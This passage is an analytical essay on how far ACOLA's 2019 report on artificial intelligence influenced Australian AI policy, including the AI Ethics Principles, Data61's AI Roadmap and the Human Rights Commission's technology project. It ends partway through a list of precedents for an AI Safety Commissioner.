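# The influence of ACOLA's 2019 artificial intelligence report on Australian national AI policy

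## What did the ACOLA report recommend, and how was it received?

In July 2019 the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), through which Australia's learned academies give joint policy advice, published a report of more than 230 pages on artificial intelligence in Australia and New Zealand. The federal government later issued eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles (November 2019), adopted an AI Action Plan (June 2021), created a National AI Centre and announced further national measures in 2025 and 2026. Some of these measures look much like what the report proposed. It is harder to tell whether the report influenced them, because its authors worked closely with several of the agencies that later made the policy. Ideas could have passed in either direction, or both groups could have drawn them from somewhere else.

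### Who asked for the report, and who wrote it

ACOLA consists of four academies, which cover the humanities, science, the social sciences, and technology and engineering. The AI study was the fourth in its Horizon Scanning series, after volumes on energy storage, precision medicine and synthetic biology. Alan Finkel, then Australia's Chief Scientist (the government's senior science adviser), commissioned the series together with the National Science and Technology Council. The Prime Minister chairs that council and the Chief Scientist is its executive officer, according to the Office of the Chief Scientist's *Australia’s Chief Scientist* (2020), an overview of Finkel's term. Funding came from the Australian Research Council, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and the industry department, which is responsible for AI policy.

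An expert working group of seven academics wrote the report. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, and Neil Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie University, chaired the group. The other members were the anthropologist Genevieve Bell, the sociologist Anthony Elliott, the philosopher James Maclaurin, the engineer Iven Mareels (by then running IBM's Australian research laboratory) and the burns surgeon Fiona Wood. Their biographies in *The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence* (Walsh, Levy and colleagues, 2019) show some overlap with government research. Walsh led a group at Data61, the data and digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, and Bell headed an institute at the Australian National University that collaborated with Data61.

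Beyond the overlap in careers, the project's stakeholders were more or less the bodies that the report is supposed to have influenced. On the project's web page, *The effective and ethical development of artificial intelligence*, ACOLA thanked five stakeholders: the Office of the Chief Scientist, the industry department, the Prime Minister's department, the Australian Human Rights Commission (the Human Rights Commission) and Data61. Finkel, Adrian Turner of Data61 and the Human Rights Commissioner, Edward Santow, all took part in the project's workshops, which ran from September 2017 to August 2018. Data61 supplied an input paper on data integrity, standards and ethics, and the Human Rights Commission supplied one on human rights. If a passage on human rights in the ACOLA report resembles the Commission's own work, the simplest explanation is that the Commission provided the material for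 both.

### Six findings and three proposals that left a trail

The expert working group presented its conclusions as six "key findings" and did not draw up a list of recommendations for a minister to accept or reject. In brief, the group found that:

1. AI offers large gains in wellbeing alongside global risks, among them technological unemployment and lethal autonomous weapons, so the country needs to steer its development.
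2. Public trust will decide whether people take the technology up, and earning it requires consultation and education.
3. Safe development depends on strong governance and on regulation that leaves room for innovation.
4. AI needs data and digital infrastructure, especially for rural and remote communities.
5. The workforce will need new skills from the humanities as well as the sciences, with education from early childhood onward and a supportive immigration policy.
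6. An independently led AI body could bring government, academia and industry together.

Much of this is too general to trace. Almost any national AI strategy will call for public trust and better skills, so finding these calls in a later policy is very weak evidence of ACOLA's influence. Three proposals are specific enough to trace.

One was a national framework or strategy, which would examine the ethical, legal and social risks of AI, pick out areas of opportunity and direct development towards them. Walsh and colleagues suggested five key actions for it:

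1. Educational platforms that build public understanding of AI.
2. Guidance on procurement, above all for the public sector and for small and medium-sized businesses.
3. More responsive governance and regulation, working through existing arbiters and institutions.
4. Interdisciplinary design requirements for AI and for "cyber-physical systems", in which software controls physical equipment.
5. Investment in the core science of AI, in translational research and in AI skills.

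The group did not set a budget or deadline for the five actions, or name a minister responsible for them. In the first key finding, it also proposed an implementation framework to balance social values, data-driven innovation and responsive regulation, and suggested a national summit to agree on goals and limits. Of the five actions, procurement guidance is probably the most useful for tracing the report's influence, because it is concrete and less commonly recommended than education or research funding.

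A second proposal was that governments should "apply existing frameworks to new ethical problems and make modifications only where necessary". Many people argue that AI needs a new set of legal frameworks and ethical guidelines, but the expert working group thought that human rights frameworks, together with national and international rules on privacy and data security, could already govern much of AI. It did see a case for updating competition policy, because of emerging data monopolies.

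The report's chapters are less cautious than that summary. Walsh and colleagues warned that legal liability, which normally requires someone to be at fault, stops working well when a system makes decisions at a distance from its creator and operator. They pointed to New Zealand's no-fault accident compensation as a possible model. Lawyers might even have to replace foreseeability, the test of whether a person could have anticipated the harm. The group thought a standard way to appeal algorithmic decisions would be useful in both the public and private sectors. It also suggested that Australia and New Zealand consider a legal right to an explanation, and saw an opportunity to enforce it more strongly than the European Union does. These proposals are compatible with "only where necessary" if each change counts as necessary. But a government could then cite the report whether it left the law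 alone or rewrote it, so a policy that matches the report is weak evidence that the report influenced it.

The proposal for an independent AI body is similarly loose. The group compared the body to the Australian Communications and Media Authority, which regulates the communications sector, and in the chapter on regulation listed rule making, monitoring, enforcement and dispute resolution among its possible functions, which makes it sound like a regulator. In the sixth key finding it sounds much more like a research institute, where people from different disciplines would run long-term projects, train and exchange staff, and share resources. The group left open whether government should create a new organisation or enlarge an existing one. It named Data61 and Standards Australia, the national standards organisation, as bodies that might take on the work, though neither is a regulator. How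 far any later institution fulfils the proposal therefore depends heavily on which version is used for comparison. The group also credited the idea of "responsible innovation", which the body was meant to promote, to a 2018 publication by the Human Rights Commission, so the proposal was not wholly ACOLA's own.

All of these proposals were about narrow AI, which Walsh and colleagues described as relatively simple systems limited to narrow problem domains. Their example was AlphaZero, a program that had learned to play chess and Go better than people but could not learn poker, translate English into Mandarin or read an x-ray. General-purpose models have since made this example outdated. The group set aside artificial general intelligence, meaning programs that match the full breadth of human ability, because it might never be achieved and would probably take "many decades or even centuries"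 if it were. They discussed the threat that an uncontrolled "super AI" might pose to human existence in a single short box, which placed it well beyond the report's timeframe. One of the three peer reviewers, the philosopher Huw Price, had co-founded a Cambridge centre for the study of such risks, but ACOLA did not ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions. The ACOLA report is therefore an unlikely source for later Australian policy on general-purpose models or catastrophic risk.

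### The ethical certificate

In the report's third key finding, the expert working group proposed an ethical certificate and privacy labelling system for low-risk consumer technologies such as smartphones and home assistants. Experts, consumer groups and industry groups would maintain the system, and an independent auditor would review it.

The certificate was Finkel's idea. He proposed it in *Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2018 keynote to the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA) (Finkel, 2018). To help people trust AI as they trust other human beings, he suggested a trustmark with the working title "Turing Certificate", after the mathematician Alan Turing. CEDA's *Trustmark needed to ensure ethical application of AI* describes a scheme similar to Fairtrade labelling. Independent auditors would examine an applicant company's products, business processes and continuing compliance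 with a published standard. A company that passed could display the stamp, and consumers and governments could then favour it when buying. Finkel wanted the stamp to cover the organisation as well as the product.

The Transport Workers Union called the scheme "miles off" and wanted direct regulation, and the federal Opposition was poised to reject it, according to iTnews' *Chief Scientist's 'Turing stamp' for AI blasted*. Stoljar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argued in *Artificial Intelligence* that Finkel had conflated two notions of AI, one of which raises a moral challenge that is new but not pressing.

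ACOLA repeated the proposal that October in a submission to the Human Rights Commission, *Consultation on Human Rights and Technology Issues Paper* (2018), introducing the certificate with the words "As proposed by Australia's Chief Scientist, Dr Alan Finkel". The same two sentences appeared in the report's third key finding the following July, without the attribution to Finkel and with "or" changed to "and" before "privacy labelling system". Finkel, who commissioned the study, had by then been promoting the certificate for more than a year, but a reader who had only the report would think the expert working group had come up with it. Finkel also sat on the expert reference group for the Commission's project, so ACOLA's submission put his own proposal to a project he was advising.

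In July 2018, Finkel opened the Commission's conference on human rights and technology with a speech titled with his favourite question, *What kind of society do we want to be?* He told the audience to ask it at every decision point about new technology (Finkel, 2018). The expert working group also wrote nearly the same words into its introduction, and Finkel asked the question again when he launched the report.

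In March 2020, Standards Australia (2020) released a roadmap for AI standards, which the industry department had commissioned. Finkel's office later wrote that the roadmap recommended the certificate. The office is an interested party, and even by its account the recommendation probably came through Finkel himself, who had raised the certificate directly with Standards Australia. In August 2020, Finkel (2020) claimed in *AI* only that "tentative steps in the right direction" had followed, and he repeated that a voluntary mark suited only low-risk consumer products. When his term ended that December, the Office of the Chief Scientist could cite a recommendation but no working scheme.

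### The reception

ACOLA released the report in Canberra on 30 July 2019, and much of the coverage repeated its press release, *Human Intelligence the key to the Artificial Intelligence age* (2019). Three trade outlets ran passages from the release nearly word for word: Process Online in *AI can enhance Australia's wellbeing*, PACE Today, and I-Connect007 in *Human Intelligence Key to the Artificial Intelligence Age*. Cranenburgh (2019) wrote her own article for an engineering magazine, *New report asks what kind of relationship Australians want with AI*, but led with Finkel's remarks at the launch. These articles show that the release circulated among engineers and manufacturers, but not that anyone outside the project had assessed the proposals.

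The warmer responses came from people with a stake in the work. The Australian Academy of Health and Medical Sciences, which had collaborated on the study, welcomed the report in *ACOLA calls for action to harness the opportunities of AI* (2019). The University of South Australia (2019), which employed Elliott, also promoted it. Elliott wrote an article in his own name calling for a national summit on AI, but this was not independent support. He discloses in the repost, Melbourne PC User Group's *How Australia can make AI work for our economy*, that he had spent nine months on the expert working group, whose first key finding already included the summit.

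A year after the launch, Finkel, who had helped to commission the study, called the report "the best of its kind that I've seen" at an event that ACOLA co-hosted. In its annual report, ACOLA (2020) credited the Horizon Scanning studies with an important role in "influencing and supporting" the government's thinking on complex policy questions. ACOLA made this claim about the series as a whole, in a report on a financial year that ended a month before the AI report came out.

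There is almost no independent assessment of the report. No newspaper analysis, scholarly review, parliamentary debate in Hansard or ministerial statement that engages with its proposals has been found, nor has a formal government response. Some may exist in sources that are hard to search. The lack of a public response also does not prove that officials ignored the report, since they can use a report without saying so publicly. Ministers may also have felt no need to reply to a document made up of findings. Finkel said of his own reviews that governments had no obligation to act on them.

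In its overview of Finkel's term, the Office of the Chief Scientist reported results where it had them. It noted that the government responded to his 2016 roadmap for research infrastructure with a $1.9 billion investment plan in the 2018 Budget. For the AI study, it recorded only that the Prime Minister's National Science and Technology Council had commissioned it and that ACOLA had delivered it. It also listed AI among the subjects the council discussed over eight meetings, and members may have had the report by then. The Office was trying to show what five years of work had achieved, so the lack of any recorded government response to the report makes a strong but unpublicised one less likely.

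### Four kinds of evidence

There is no official response to the report, so the case that it influenced policy depends on four kinds of evidence, some stronger than others.

A citation by name is the most direct evidence that the ACOLA report influenced a policy document. It shows that the drafters knew of the report, but citing it for a statistic is much weaker evidence of influence than adopting one of its proposals.

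ACOLA made a submission to the Human Rights Commission in 2018 and another in 2019 on the government's draft ethics framework. Each submission shows that officials had access to ACOLA's arguments before they made their decisions. Determining whether the arguments changed anything would require comparing drafts from before and after the submissions.

People the groups had in common, such as Walsh at Data61 or Finkel on the Commission's reference group, could have carried ideas between them. Those ideas could have moved in either direction, so the overlap alone does not show who persuaded whom.

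The remaining evidence is matching content, which is the easiest kind to collect and to overinterpret. A match counts here only if it has no likelier source. The certificate doesn't count, because Finkel had gone to Standards Australia himself. Other matches don't count because the government's decisions came first. Walsh and colleagues noted in their chapter on human rights that the government had already announced a technology roadmap, a standards framework and a national AI ethics framework. The decision to produce those documents therefore cannot have come from the ACOLA report, though the report may have influenced their contents.

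## Did the report shape the AI Ethics Principles and Data61's AI Roadmap?

The government committed to both documents more than a year before the ACOLA report came out. In the May 2018 budget it announced $29.9 million for AI and machine learning, along with a technology roadmap, a standards framework and a national ethics framework. Data61 wrote the roadmap and a discussion paper for the ethics framework. The industry department released the discussion paper on 5 April 2019, according to the Gradient Institute's *Our response to 'Artificial Intelligence: Australia's Ethics Framework'*. It contained eight draft principles, which were open for public comment until 31 May. The ACOLA report followed on 30 July and the final AI Ethics Principles in November. The AI Roadmap also came out late in 2019. The published ACOLA report was therefore too late to affect the draft principles, but it could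 have affected the final ones and the roadmap.

Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues (2019) already knew roughly what ACOLA was going to publish when they wrote Data61's discussion paper, *Artificial Intelligence: Australia's Ethics Framework*. They gave the unfinished report a short section, described the two projects as concurrent, and told readers to treat ACOLA's work as "complementary" to theirs. They considered its discussions of individual agency and autonomy, and of how AI can affect a person's sense of self, especially relevant. Toby Walsh is an obvious person who could have told them about the report, since he co-chaired ACOLA's expert working group and was one of four reviewers they thanked by name. They could also have learned about it through ACOLA's workshops, in which Data61 took part.

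Dawson and colleagues named ACOLA's report only to point readers to it as forthcoming. They did not credit it for any of their principles, and none of their 219 references is to ACOLA. They credited the idea of voluntary certification of ethical AI to Finkel.

In the discussion paper, Dawson and colleagues wrote that an AI ethics framework should update existing laws and ethical standards to apply to new technologies, rather than rewrite them. This is very close to the ACOLA report's advice to apply existing frameworks and modify them only where necessary. Data61 published its version almost four months earlier, so the similarity doesn't show that the ACOLA report influenced government. The two groups were drafting at the same time and sharing people, so it's hard to say which had the idea first, or whether they reached it independently.

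### What ACOLA told the department

ACOLA's *Submission to the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science consultation* (2019) is dated 31 May, the last day for comments. ACOLA supported the plan for a national ethics framework and wrote that the eight draft principles "provide a strong framework" for developing AI ethically. It did not ask the department to add, remove or reword any of them.

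ACOLA did propose additions to the framework around the principles, namely the five key actions, including procurement guidance, that the expert working group published two months later. The department therefore had the most concrete part of the ACOLA report well before the launch, and before it settled the final principles. ACOLA also urged the government to consult widely and to teach the public which risks were realistic. For example, it said AI tends to affect tasks more than whole occupations, so job losses might be smaller than the media suggested. ACOLA offered to discuss the full report with Data61 and the department after publication. It is not known whether they took up the offer.

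Most of the five actions would be difficult to trace even if the department had adopted them. Dawson and colleagues had already proposed a "toolkit" of nine measures to accompany their principles, including training and standards, collaboration between industry and academia, best practice guidelines, public consultation, and ways for people to appeal against automated decisions. Any later emphasis on education or collaboration could have come from that toolkit. Procurement guidance is the exception, because it was not among the nine measures. It isn't in the final principles either, but we can infer little from this about what officials thought of the idea, because a list of ethical principles would not normally include advice on purchasing.

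### How the principles changed

The department kept the number of principles at eight but changed their contents considerably. The table compares Data61's draft with the final text in the Australian Government Architecture's *Australia's artificial intelligence ethics principles*, part of the federal government's guidance on digital systems.

| Draft, April 2019 | Final, November 2019 | Main change |
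|---|---|---|
| Generates net-benefits | Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | The draft required benefits to people that exceeded the costs. The final version drops that test and adds society and the environment. |
| Do no harm | No direct successor | The ban on designing civilian AI to harm or deceive people disappears. |
| Regulatory and legal compliance | No direct successor | Obeying the law is no longer a separate principle. |
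| None | Human-centred values | New: respect for human rights, diversity and individual autonomy. |
| None | Reliability and safety | New, though it covers some of the ground of "do no harm". |
| Privacy protection | Privacy protection and security | Data security joins the heading. |
| Fairness | Fairness | The final version adds inclusion and accessibility, and drops a warning about biased training data. |
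| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Same heading. |
| Contestability | Contestability | Same heading. |
| Accountability | Accountability | Same heading. |

The tone changed as well. Data61 had mostly written that AI systems "must" do things, and the department preferred "should".

ACOLA's submission is a poor explanation for these changes. ACOLA had endorsed all eight draft principles, and the department then dropped two of them and rewrote a third. ACOLA did write that a national framework should "promote wellbeing", and "wellbeing" is in the subtitle of its report, which officials could have read between July and November. But Dawson and colleagues had already used the word in April, when they named the wellbeing of Australians as their "top priority" and wrote that technology should serve people's interests and align with human values. They also summarised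 principles from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that included human rights and human wellbeing, and draft European guidelines that called for "human centric" AI.

The AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, are a much more likely influence on the department's revisions. OECD members, including Australia, approved them on 22 May 2019, after the draft Australian principles had appeared and before the department revised them. The first of the five OECD principles was "Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being", and the second was "Human-centred values and fairness". The second listed human rights, autonomy and diversity among the values to respect, and the Australian principle on human-centred values covers the same three. The new Australian principle on reliability and safety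 and the addition of security to the privacy principle correspond to another OECD principle, on "robustness, security and safety". The department's final text also calls for "transparency and responsible disclosure", a phrase from the OECD principles.

The OECD text, which the Australian government had just endorsed, accounts for the two new headings, the rewritten one and some of the exact wording. The evidence is still matching content rather than an admission by the drafters, but the match is far closer than anything in ACOLA's submission. Autonomy is perhaps the best remaining case for ACOLA's influence, since Dawson and colleagues had singled out ACOLA's work on it but had no autonomy principle of their own. Even there the OECD is the likelier source, because autonomy appears in its text beside the other two values the department adopted.

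Other submissions may have pushed in the same direction. Roger Clarke, who announced his submission on a mailing list, objected to the "very limited scope" of the draft's core principles, its weak analysis of threats and risks, and its lack of regulatory measures. A complaint that the principles were too narrow gives a department more reason to rewrite them than ACOLA's praise does. The Consumer Policy Research Centre supported an ethics framework in its *Submission to Department of Industry, Innovation and Science*, but wanted stronger consumer law to go with it.

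The department's account is brief. Salinger Privacy (2019), a consultancy that had helped write a joint submission, quoted officials as saying that they had studied the submissions and consulted AI experts, including academics, before revising the principles. It added that the department had not contacted anyone who wrote the joint submission. ACOLA's ideas could have reached the drafters in conversation if the academics included Walsh or another member of the expert working group, but this is a guess.

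### The reviewers of the AI Roadmap

ACOLA had better access to the AI Roadmap. Hajkowicz, Karimi and colleagues (2019) thanked eight peer reviewers by name for their input on early drafts of the roadmap, titled *Artificial intelligence: Solving problems, growing the economy and improving our quality of life*. One was Lauren Palmer, then ACOLA's interim chief executive. Another was Walsh, who therefore reviewed both of Data61's documents while co-chairing ACOLA's study. Both had the chance to raise the ACOLA report's arguments with Hajkowicz and colleagues.

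The roadmap's text shows little sign of ACOLA's influence. None of its 151 references is to ACOLA, and it doesn't discuss the ACOLA report, even though the discussion paper had told readers to expect it. Hajkowicz and colleagues cited a web page they had consulted on 13 September 2019, more than six weeks after ACOLA's launch, so they were still working on their sources when the report was available. Palmer and Walsh's names are evidence of little more than access. Authors do sometimes absorb a reviewer's advice without citing the reviewer's other work, though, and comparing the early drafts with the published roadmap might show what the two changed.

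The roadmap is also a different kind of document. Hajkowicz and colleagues were mainly interested in where Australia could make money from AI while solving problems at home. They recommended three areas of specialisation:

1. Health, ageing and disability.
2. Cities, towns and infrastructure.
3. Natural resources and the environment.

They chose these by asking where Australia already had strengths, where it had large problems to solve, and where it could sell the solutions abroad. The expert working group had also wanted a national strategy to find areas of opportunity and direct development towards them. But the government had ordered the roadmap in 2018, and Hajkowicz and colleagues drew their case for specialisation from economic studies of Europe and the OECD countries.

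The two reports also make similar recommendations on skills, but Hajkowicz and colleagues drew on other sources. ACOLA wanted AI education to begin in early childhood, and Hajkowicz and colleagues wanted better mathematics teaching from kindergarten. They cited an American study that followed 1,364 children and found that mathematical skill at four and a half predicted achievement at fifteen. Both groups also valued human skills alongside technical ones, and Hajkowicz and colleagues relied on research from Harvard and Indiana University for this point.

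The two documents differ on immigration. Hajkowicz and colleagues estimated that Australia had 6,600 specialist AI workers and would need between 32,000 and 161,000 by 2030. They proposed training and retraining people but did not include ACOLA's proposal for a supportive immigration policy, which would have been an obvious addition.

### Ecosystems or a new institution?

The roadmap differs most clearly from the ACOLA report in its approach to institutions. The expert working group had proposed an independent AI body, but Hajkowicz and colleagues preferred "ecosystems", by which they meant networks of existing companies, agencies and research groups that share ideas and resources. They took the term from a 1993 *Harvard Business Review* article about Apple and its suppliers, and cited a recent reorganisation at the Commonwealth Bank as an Australian example. They argued that Australia's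 AI expertise was already spread across many organisations and places, so connecting it could work better than "building entirely new institutions".

This isn't quite a rejection of ACOLA's proposal, since the expert working group had itself named Data61 as a possible home for the work. Hajkowicz and colleagues were also discussing how to build up research and industry. They did not consider whether Australia needed a body to make rules or settle disputes, which was the more ambitious version of ACOLA's proposal. Still, a reader of the roadmap would conclude that a new AI institute was unnecessary, and Data61, as an existing institute, had some interest in that conclusion.

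Walsh seems to have wanted more central direction than the roadmap offered. In April 2019, in remarks that the trade outlet FST took from the *Australian Financial Review*, he complained that the $29.9 million would not make Australia competitive. FST put the sum, spread over four years, at a fifth of Singapore's investment. Walsh added that government "has to be the central authority managing our limited resources". Hajkowicz and colleagues suggested only that the government could consider leading the coordination of a specialisation strategy. If Walsh argued for central direction as a reviewer, he had little effect on the roadmap.

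### A shared definition of AI

The most striking similarity in wording between the ACOLA report and the AI Roadmap is in their definitions of AI. Both describe it as "a collection of interrelated technologies" used to solve problems. The phrase is unusual enough that coincidence is unlikely, and the roadmap came out after the ACOLA report, which suggests that Data61 borrowed the phrase.

Data61 published the phrase first, in April 2019, when Dawson and colleagues defined AI as a collection of interrelated technologies used to solve problems autonomously and perform tasks "without explicit guidance from a human being". Hajkowicz and colleagues repeated this definition word for word in the body of the roadmap. Stefan Hajkowicz and one other researcher worked on both documents, so the roadmap team had no need to get it from ACOLA. In the executive summary, Hajkowicz and colleagues softened the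 definition, writing that AI works without explicit guidance only "in some cases".

It is less clear how the phrase also got into the ACOLA report. ACOLA's May submission did not define AI. The expert working group could have taken the wording from the discussion paper, which Walsh had reviewed, Data61 could have taken it from an ACOLA draft, or both could have copied an older source. Based on the publication dates, the shared wording is slightly better evidence that Data61 influenced ACOLA than the reverse.

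### What became of the principles

The government launched the AI Ethics Principles as a voluntary scheme and recruited businesses to try them. National Australia Bank, Commonwealth Bank, Telstra, Microsoft and the software company Flamingo AI had signed up by the time of the release, according to Digital Watch's *Australia releases AI ethics principles*, which summarised the minister's announcement. Agreeing to a pilot required little of these companies, and it doesn't show that the principles changed any of their products.

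Salinger Privacy called parts of the revised text "valueless statements of the bleeding obvious". It thought Data61 had treated consent as the solution to every privacy problem, and that the department had merely replaced consent with anonymising data. Another commentator, in *If society seeks or needs responsible development and use of AI technologies*, thought the government should have asked whether responsible AI was a matter for ethics or for law before debating whether these were the right eight principles. Dawson and colleagues had conceded part of this in April, when they wrote that an ethical framework "on its own" would not ensure safe and ethical AI. ACOLA had also wanted responsive regulation alongside the principles, so the voluntary scheme gave it only part of what it had asked for.

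The principles still lasted, mostly inside government. Australian governments later built the *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* around all eight, with practices for applying each one. Guidance published by the Department of Finance says agencies must judge whether the benefits of a use of AI outweigh its risks and comply with legal protections for human rights. These practices partly restore what was cut from Data61's draft, which had separate principles for net benefit and legal compliance.

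The assurance framework also names procurement as one of five mechanisms for putting the principles into effect. The most traceable of ACOLA's five actions concerns procurement too, and this is the only place it appears alongside the AI Ethics Principles. The overlap is weak evidence of influence, because governments buy much of their software and anyone writing rules for their use of AI would probably have to cover purchasing.

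By 2026 the status of the principles was ambiguous. On its page *Australia's AI Ethics Principles*, the Australian Government describes them in the past tense, saying they "aimed to help" achieve safer and fairer outcomes. But the APS Academy, which trains public servants, still teaches them. Its *AI Ethics Principles*, last updated on 22 July 2026, lists all eight as a resource suitable for every public servant. The Academy calls them voluntary, high-level guidance, but also "important to consider when making any AI decisions" at work.

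## What did the Human Rights Commission take from ACOLA's work?

The Human Rights Commission cited ACOLA and asked it to do a task, so the documentary evidence is better here than for the AI Ethics Principles or the AI Roadmap. But the Commission mostly cited ACOLA in support of ideas that the Commission had already put forward. Both also proposed a national AI body, and ACOLA seems more likely to have borrowed that idea from the Commission than the other way round.

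### A project that ran late

The Commission is Australia's national human rights institution and independent of the government. It launched its Human Rights and Technology project at a conference in Sydney on 24 July 2018. In the accompanying *Human Rights and Technology Issues Paper*, Santow, Farthing and colleagues (2018) asked how Australia should regulate new technology, protect people's rights when AI helps to make decisions, and make technology accessible to people with disability. They planned to publish a discussion paper in early 2019 and a final report by early 2020.

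In January 2019 the Commission and the World Economic Forum published a white paper on who should govern AI. The Commission then missed its planned dates for both the discussion paper and the final report. The discussion paper, with 29 proposals, came out in December 2019. The final report, with 38 recommendations, went to the Attorney-General with a letter dated 1 March 2021, and the Commission released it that May. On the original timetable, the discussion paper would have appeared before the ACOLA report and could not have cited it. Because of the delay, the ACOLA report had been public for more than four months when the discussion paper came out.

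The Commission also had advice from people who had worked on the ACOLA report. The issues paper, the white paper and the final report all list Finkel, Genevieve Bell and Toby Walsh as members of the project's expert reference group. Bell and Walsh were two of the ACOLA report's seven authors. According to *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021), the group met quarterly and advised on strategy, consultation and recommendations. The Commission took sole responsibility for what it published, so Finkel, Bell and Walsh may not have agreed with all of it.

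The Commission could also get their ideas without ACOLA. In his foreword to the issues paper, Santow quoted Bell's 2017 Boyer Lectures, a public lecture series, on the need for a broader debate about what new technologies mean collectively. Bell was influencing how the Commission framed its project a year before the ACOLA report came out.

### ACOLA's early findings

ACOLA wrote to Santow on 5 October 2018, almost ten months before it released the report. Its web page for this submission, *AHRC Consultation on Human Rights and Technology* (2018), described it as early findings from the study. These findings already included the national AI strategy, its implementation framework and the national summit. ACOLA gave fully autonomous weapons as an example of a technology that the summit could rule out. It also thought schools might need to teach more civics to help protect human rights.

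ACOLA called the existing human rights framework "substantially adequate for the challenges on the horizon", though it said that legal liability might have to extend to decisions made by AI and that employees might need new protections. It was more concerned about gaps in the regulation of automated decisions, where discrimination could go unnoticed and people might never learn how a decision was reached.

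The Commission's issues paper included a chapter on automated decisions, which the Commission later made the centre of its work on AI. ACOLA wrote three months after that paper, in answer to a question the Commission had asked.

### The citations

The Commission's discussion paper referred to the ACOLA report. In its reply, *Consultation on Human Rights and Technology Discussion Paper* (April 2020), ACOLA thanked the Commission for the references and said the two organisations had already discussed many of the points ACOLA was drawing from the report. The Commission therefore knew the report well, but this doesn't show that it adopted the report's proposals.

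The discussion paper also proposed a role for ACOLA. In Proposal 26 of the 29 listed in its *Human Rights and Technology Project Discussion Paper Submission Form* (2020), the Australian Human Rights Commission wanted universities and vocational colleges to teach "human rights by design" in science, technology and engineering courses. This means considering how a technology could affect people's rights, and building in protections, while developing it. The Commission proposed that ACOLA, "with appropriate support", should consult on how to do this. ACOLA agreed, provided it received that support.

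Proposal 26 is the clearest sign that the Commission had ACOLA in mind while drafting, and the content of ACOLA's report may have contributed to the proposal. ACOLA had argued in 2018 that ethics should be at the core of education for people who develop AI, and in its report it said technical courses should cover ethics, accessibility and inclusive design. A simpler explanation is that ACOLA speaks for the learned academies, which makes it an obvious organisation to ask about university courses, and that accessible design had been one of the Commission's main subjects from the start.

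Farthing and colleagues cited ACOLA's 2020 submission twice in the final report's chapter on a national technology strategy. One citation is in a footnote listing about 30 submissions that favoured a strategy. They also quoted a sentence in which ACOLA supported a strategy that would identify major opportunities while taking account of social, ethical and legal challenges. They used it as an example of stakeholders seeing both benefits and risks in new technology.

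ACOLA had written nearly the same sentence in its 2018 submission, so this wording did pass from the expert working group into the Commission's final report. In 2018 ACOLA wanted Australia to hold social, ethical and legal "principles" as core values. By 2020 "principles" had become "challenges", which is slightly worse because it is hard to see how a challenge can be a core value.

ACOLA proposed a national AI strategy 14 months before the Commission proposed one for all new and emerging technologies, so it may have encouraged the idea, but there were other possible sources. Farthing and colleagues counted more than 25 countries and intergovernmental organisations with strategies of this kind, and took examples from Germany, Canada and France. The Commission's 2019 proposal also concentrated on human rights, leadership, regulation and education, and had no real equivalent of the data-driven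 innovation in ACOLA's implementation framework.

Farthing and colleagues also didn't cite ACOLA in places where they easily could have. They wrote in their executive summary that there was widespread recognition of the need to uphold human rights and respond to ethical risks, and cited four government publications, one of them by Data61, but not the ACOLA report. They cited Data61's AI Roadmap on the need for specialist AI workers. They listed 13 submissions in favour of including education in the strategy but left out ACOLA's, which had a section on the subject. They don't seem to have relied much on the ACOLA report.

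### New laws or existing ones?

The Commission wanted considerably more new law than ACOLA did. It was mainly concerned with "AI-informed" decisions, meaning those in which AI plays a material part and which have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. In December 2019 it proposed legislation that would:

- require organisations to tell people when they use AI in such a decision;
- let people demand an explanation, if they would have been entitled to one without AI;
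- presume that whoever deploys the system is legally liable for its use, unless they can show otherwise.

The final report went further in some respects. Farthing and colleagues recommended that the government assess the effect on human rights before using AI to make administrative decisions, and that it let people affected by those decisions have an independent body reconsider them on their merits. They also recommended banning companies from making decisions with opaque "black box" systems and giving people somewhere to appeal against companies' AI-informed decisions.

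This is far from "substantially adequate", but the disagreement with ACOLA is smaller than it looks. The proposed right to an explanation extends an entitlement that people already have. When the discussion paper came out, Sadler, in *Edward Santow on AI and human rights*, reported Santow's view that Australia had to enforce its existing laws better as well as fill the gaps. Farthing and colleagues thought that regulation should usually address the outcome of using a technology, and that few technologies needed their own rules. ACOLA could have agreed with all of this. Yet Farthing and colleagues cited Microsoft, the Commonwealth Bank and two other organisations, rather than ACOLA, for the view that existing law should be understood and applied correctly.

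The detailed chapters of the ACOLA report are closer to the Commission's recommendations, because Walsh and colleagues discussed both a standard way to appeal algorithmic decisions and a legal right to an explanation. Here too, other sources are more likely. Farthing and colleagues noted that the phrase "legal or similarly significant effect" appears in the European Union's data protection regulation. Some of the shared material may also have come from the input paper that the Australian Human Rights Commission (2018) wrote for ACOLA's study. The Commission did not take up ACOLA's interest in no-fault compensation and instead tried to settle who should be legally liable.

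The difference is clearer on facial recognition. In 2019 the Commission proposed a moratorium on using it in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, until Australia had a proper legal framework. By 2021 Farthing and colleagues had widened the proposal to other biometric technologies, which identify people from their physical characteristics, and narrowed it to high-risk decisions. They worried about surveillance and high error rates for certain racial groups, which could lead to serious injustice in policing. They treated biometrics as an exception to their general rule, and compared it with nuclear technology and aviation, which also have their own laws. ACOLA did not mention facial recognition in either of its submissions, so the moratorium is unlikely to have come from them.

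The Commission probably didn't get the idea of using procurement rules to protect human rights from ACOLA. Guidance on buying AI was the easiest to trace of ACOLA's five key actions, and five months after the ACOLA report, the Commission proposed that government purchasing rules should require adequate human rights protections in AI systems used for decisions. But the Commission had already raised procurement in its January 2019 white paper, and ACOLA's 2018 submission had not mentioned it.

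### Where the AI Safety Commissioner came from

The Commission's most ambitious institutional proposal was an AI Safety Commissioner, an independent statutory office that would lead national work on the safe use of AI. The Commission first proposed it in the discussion paper, five months after Walsh and colleagues had proposed an independent AI body. On those dates alone, the Commission could have taken the idea from ACOLA.

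The Commission had been working on the idea for longer than that, however. In the January 2019 white paper, Davis, Farthing and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: governance and leadership*, asked whether Australia needed a "Responsible Innovation Organisation". They presented this as a follow-up to a question in the 2018 issues paper about better governance of new technology. They also named three precedents:

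1. The University of Technology Sydney had recommended a Technology Assessment Office in its submission to the project.
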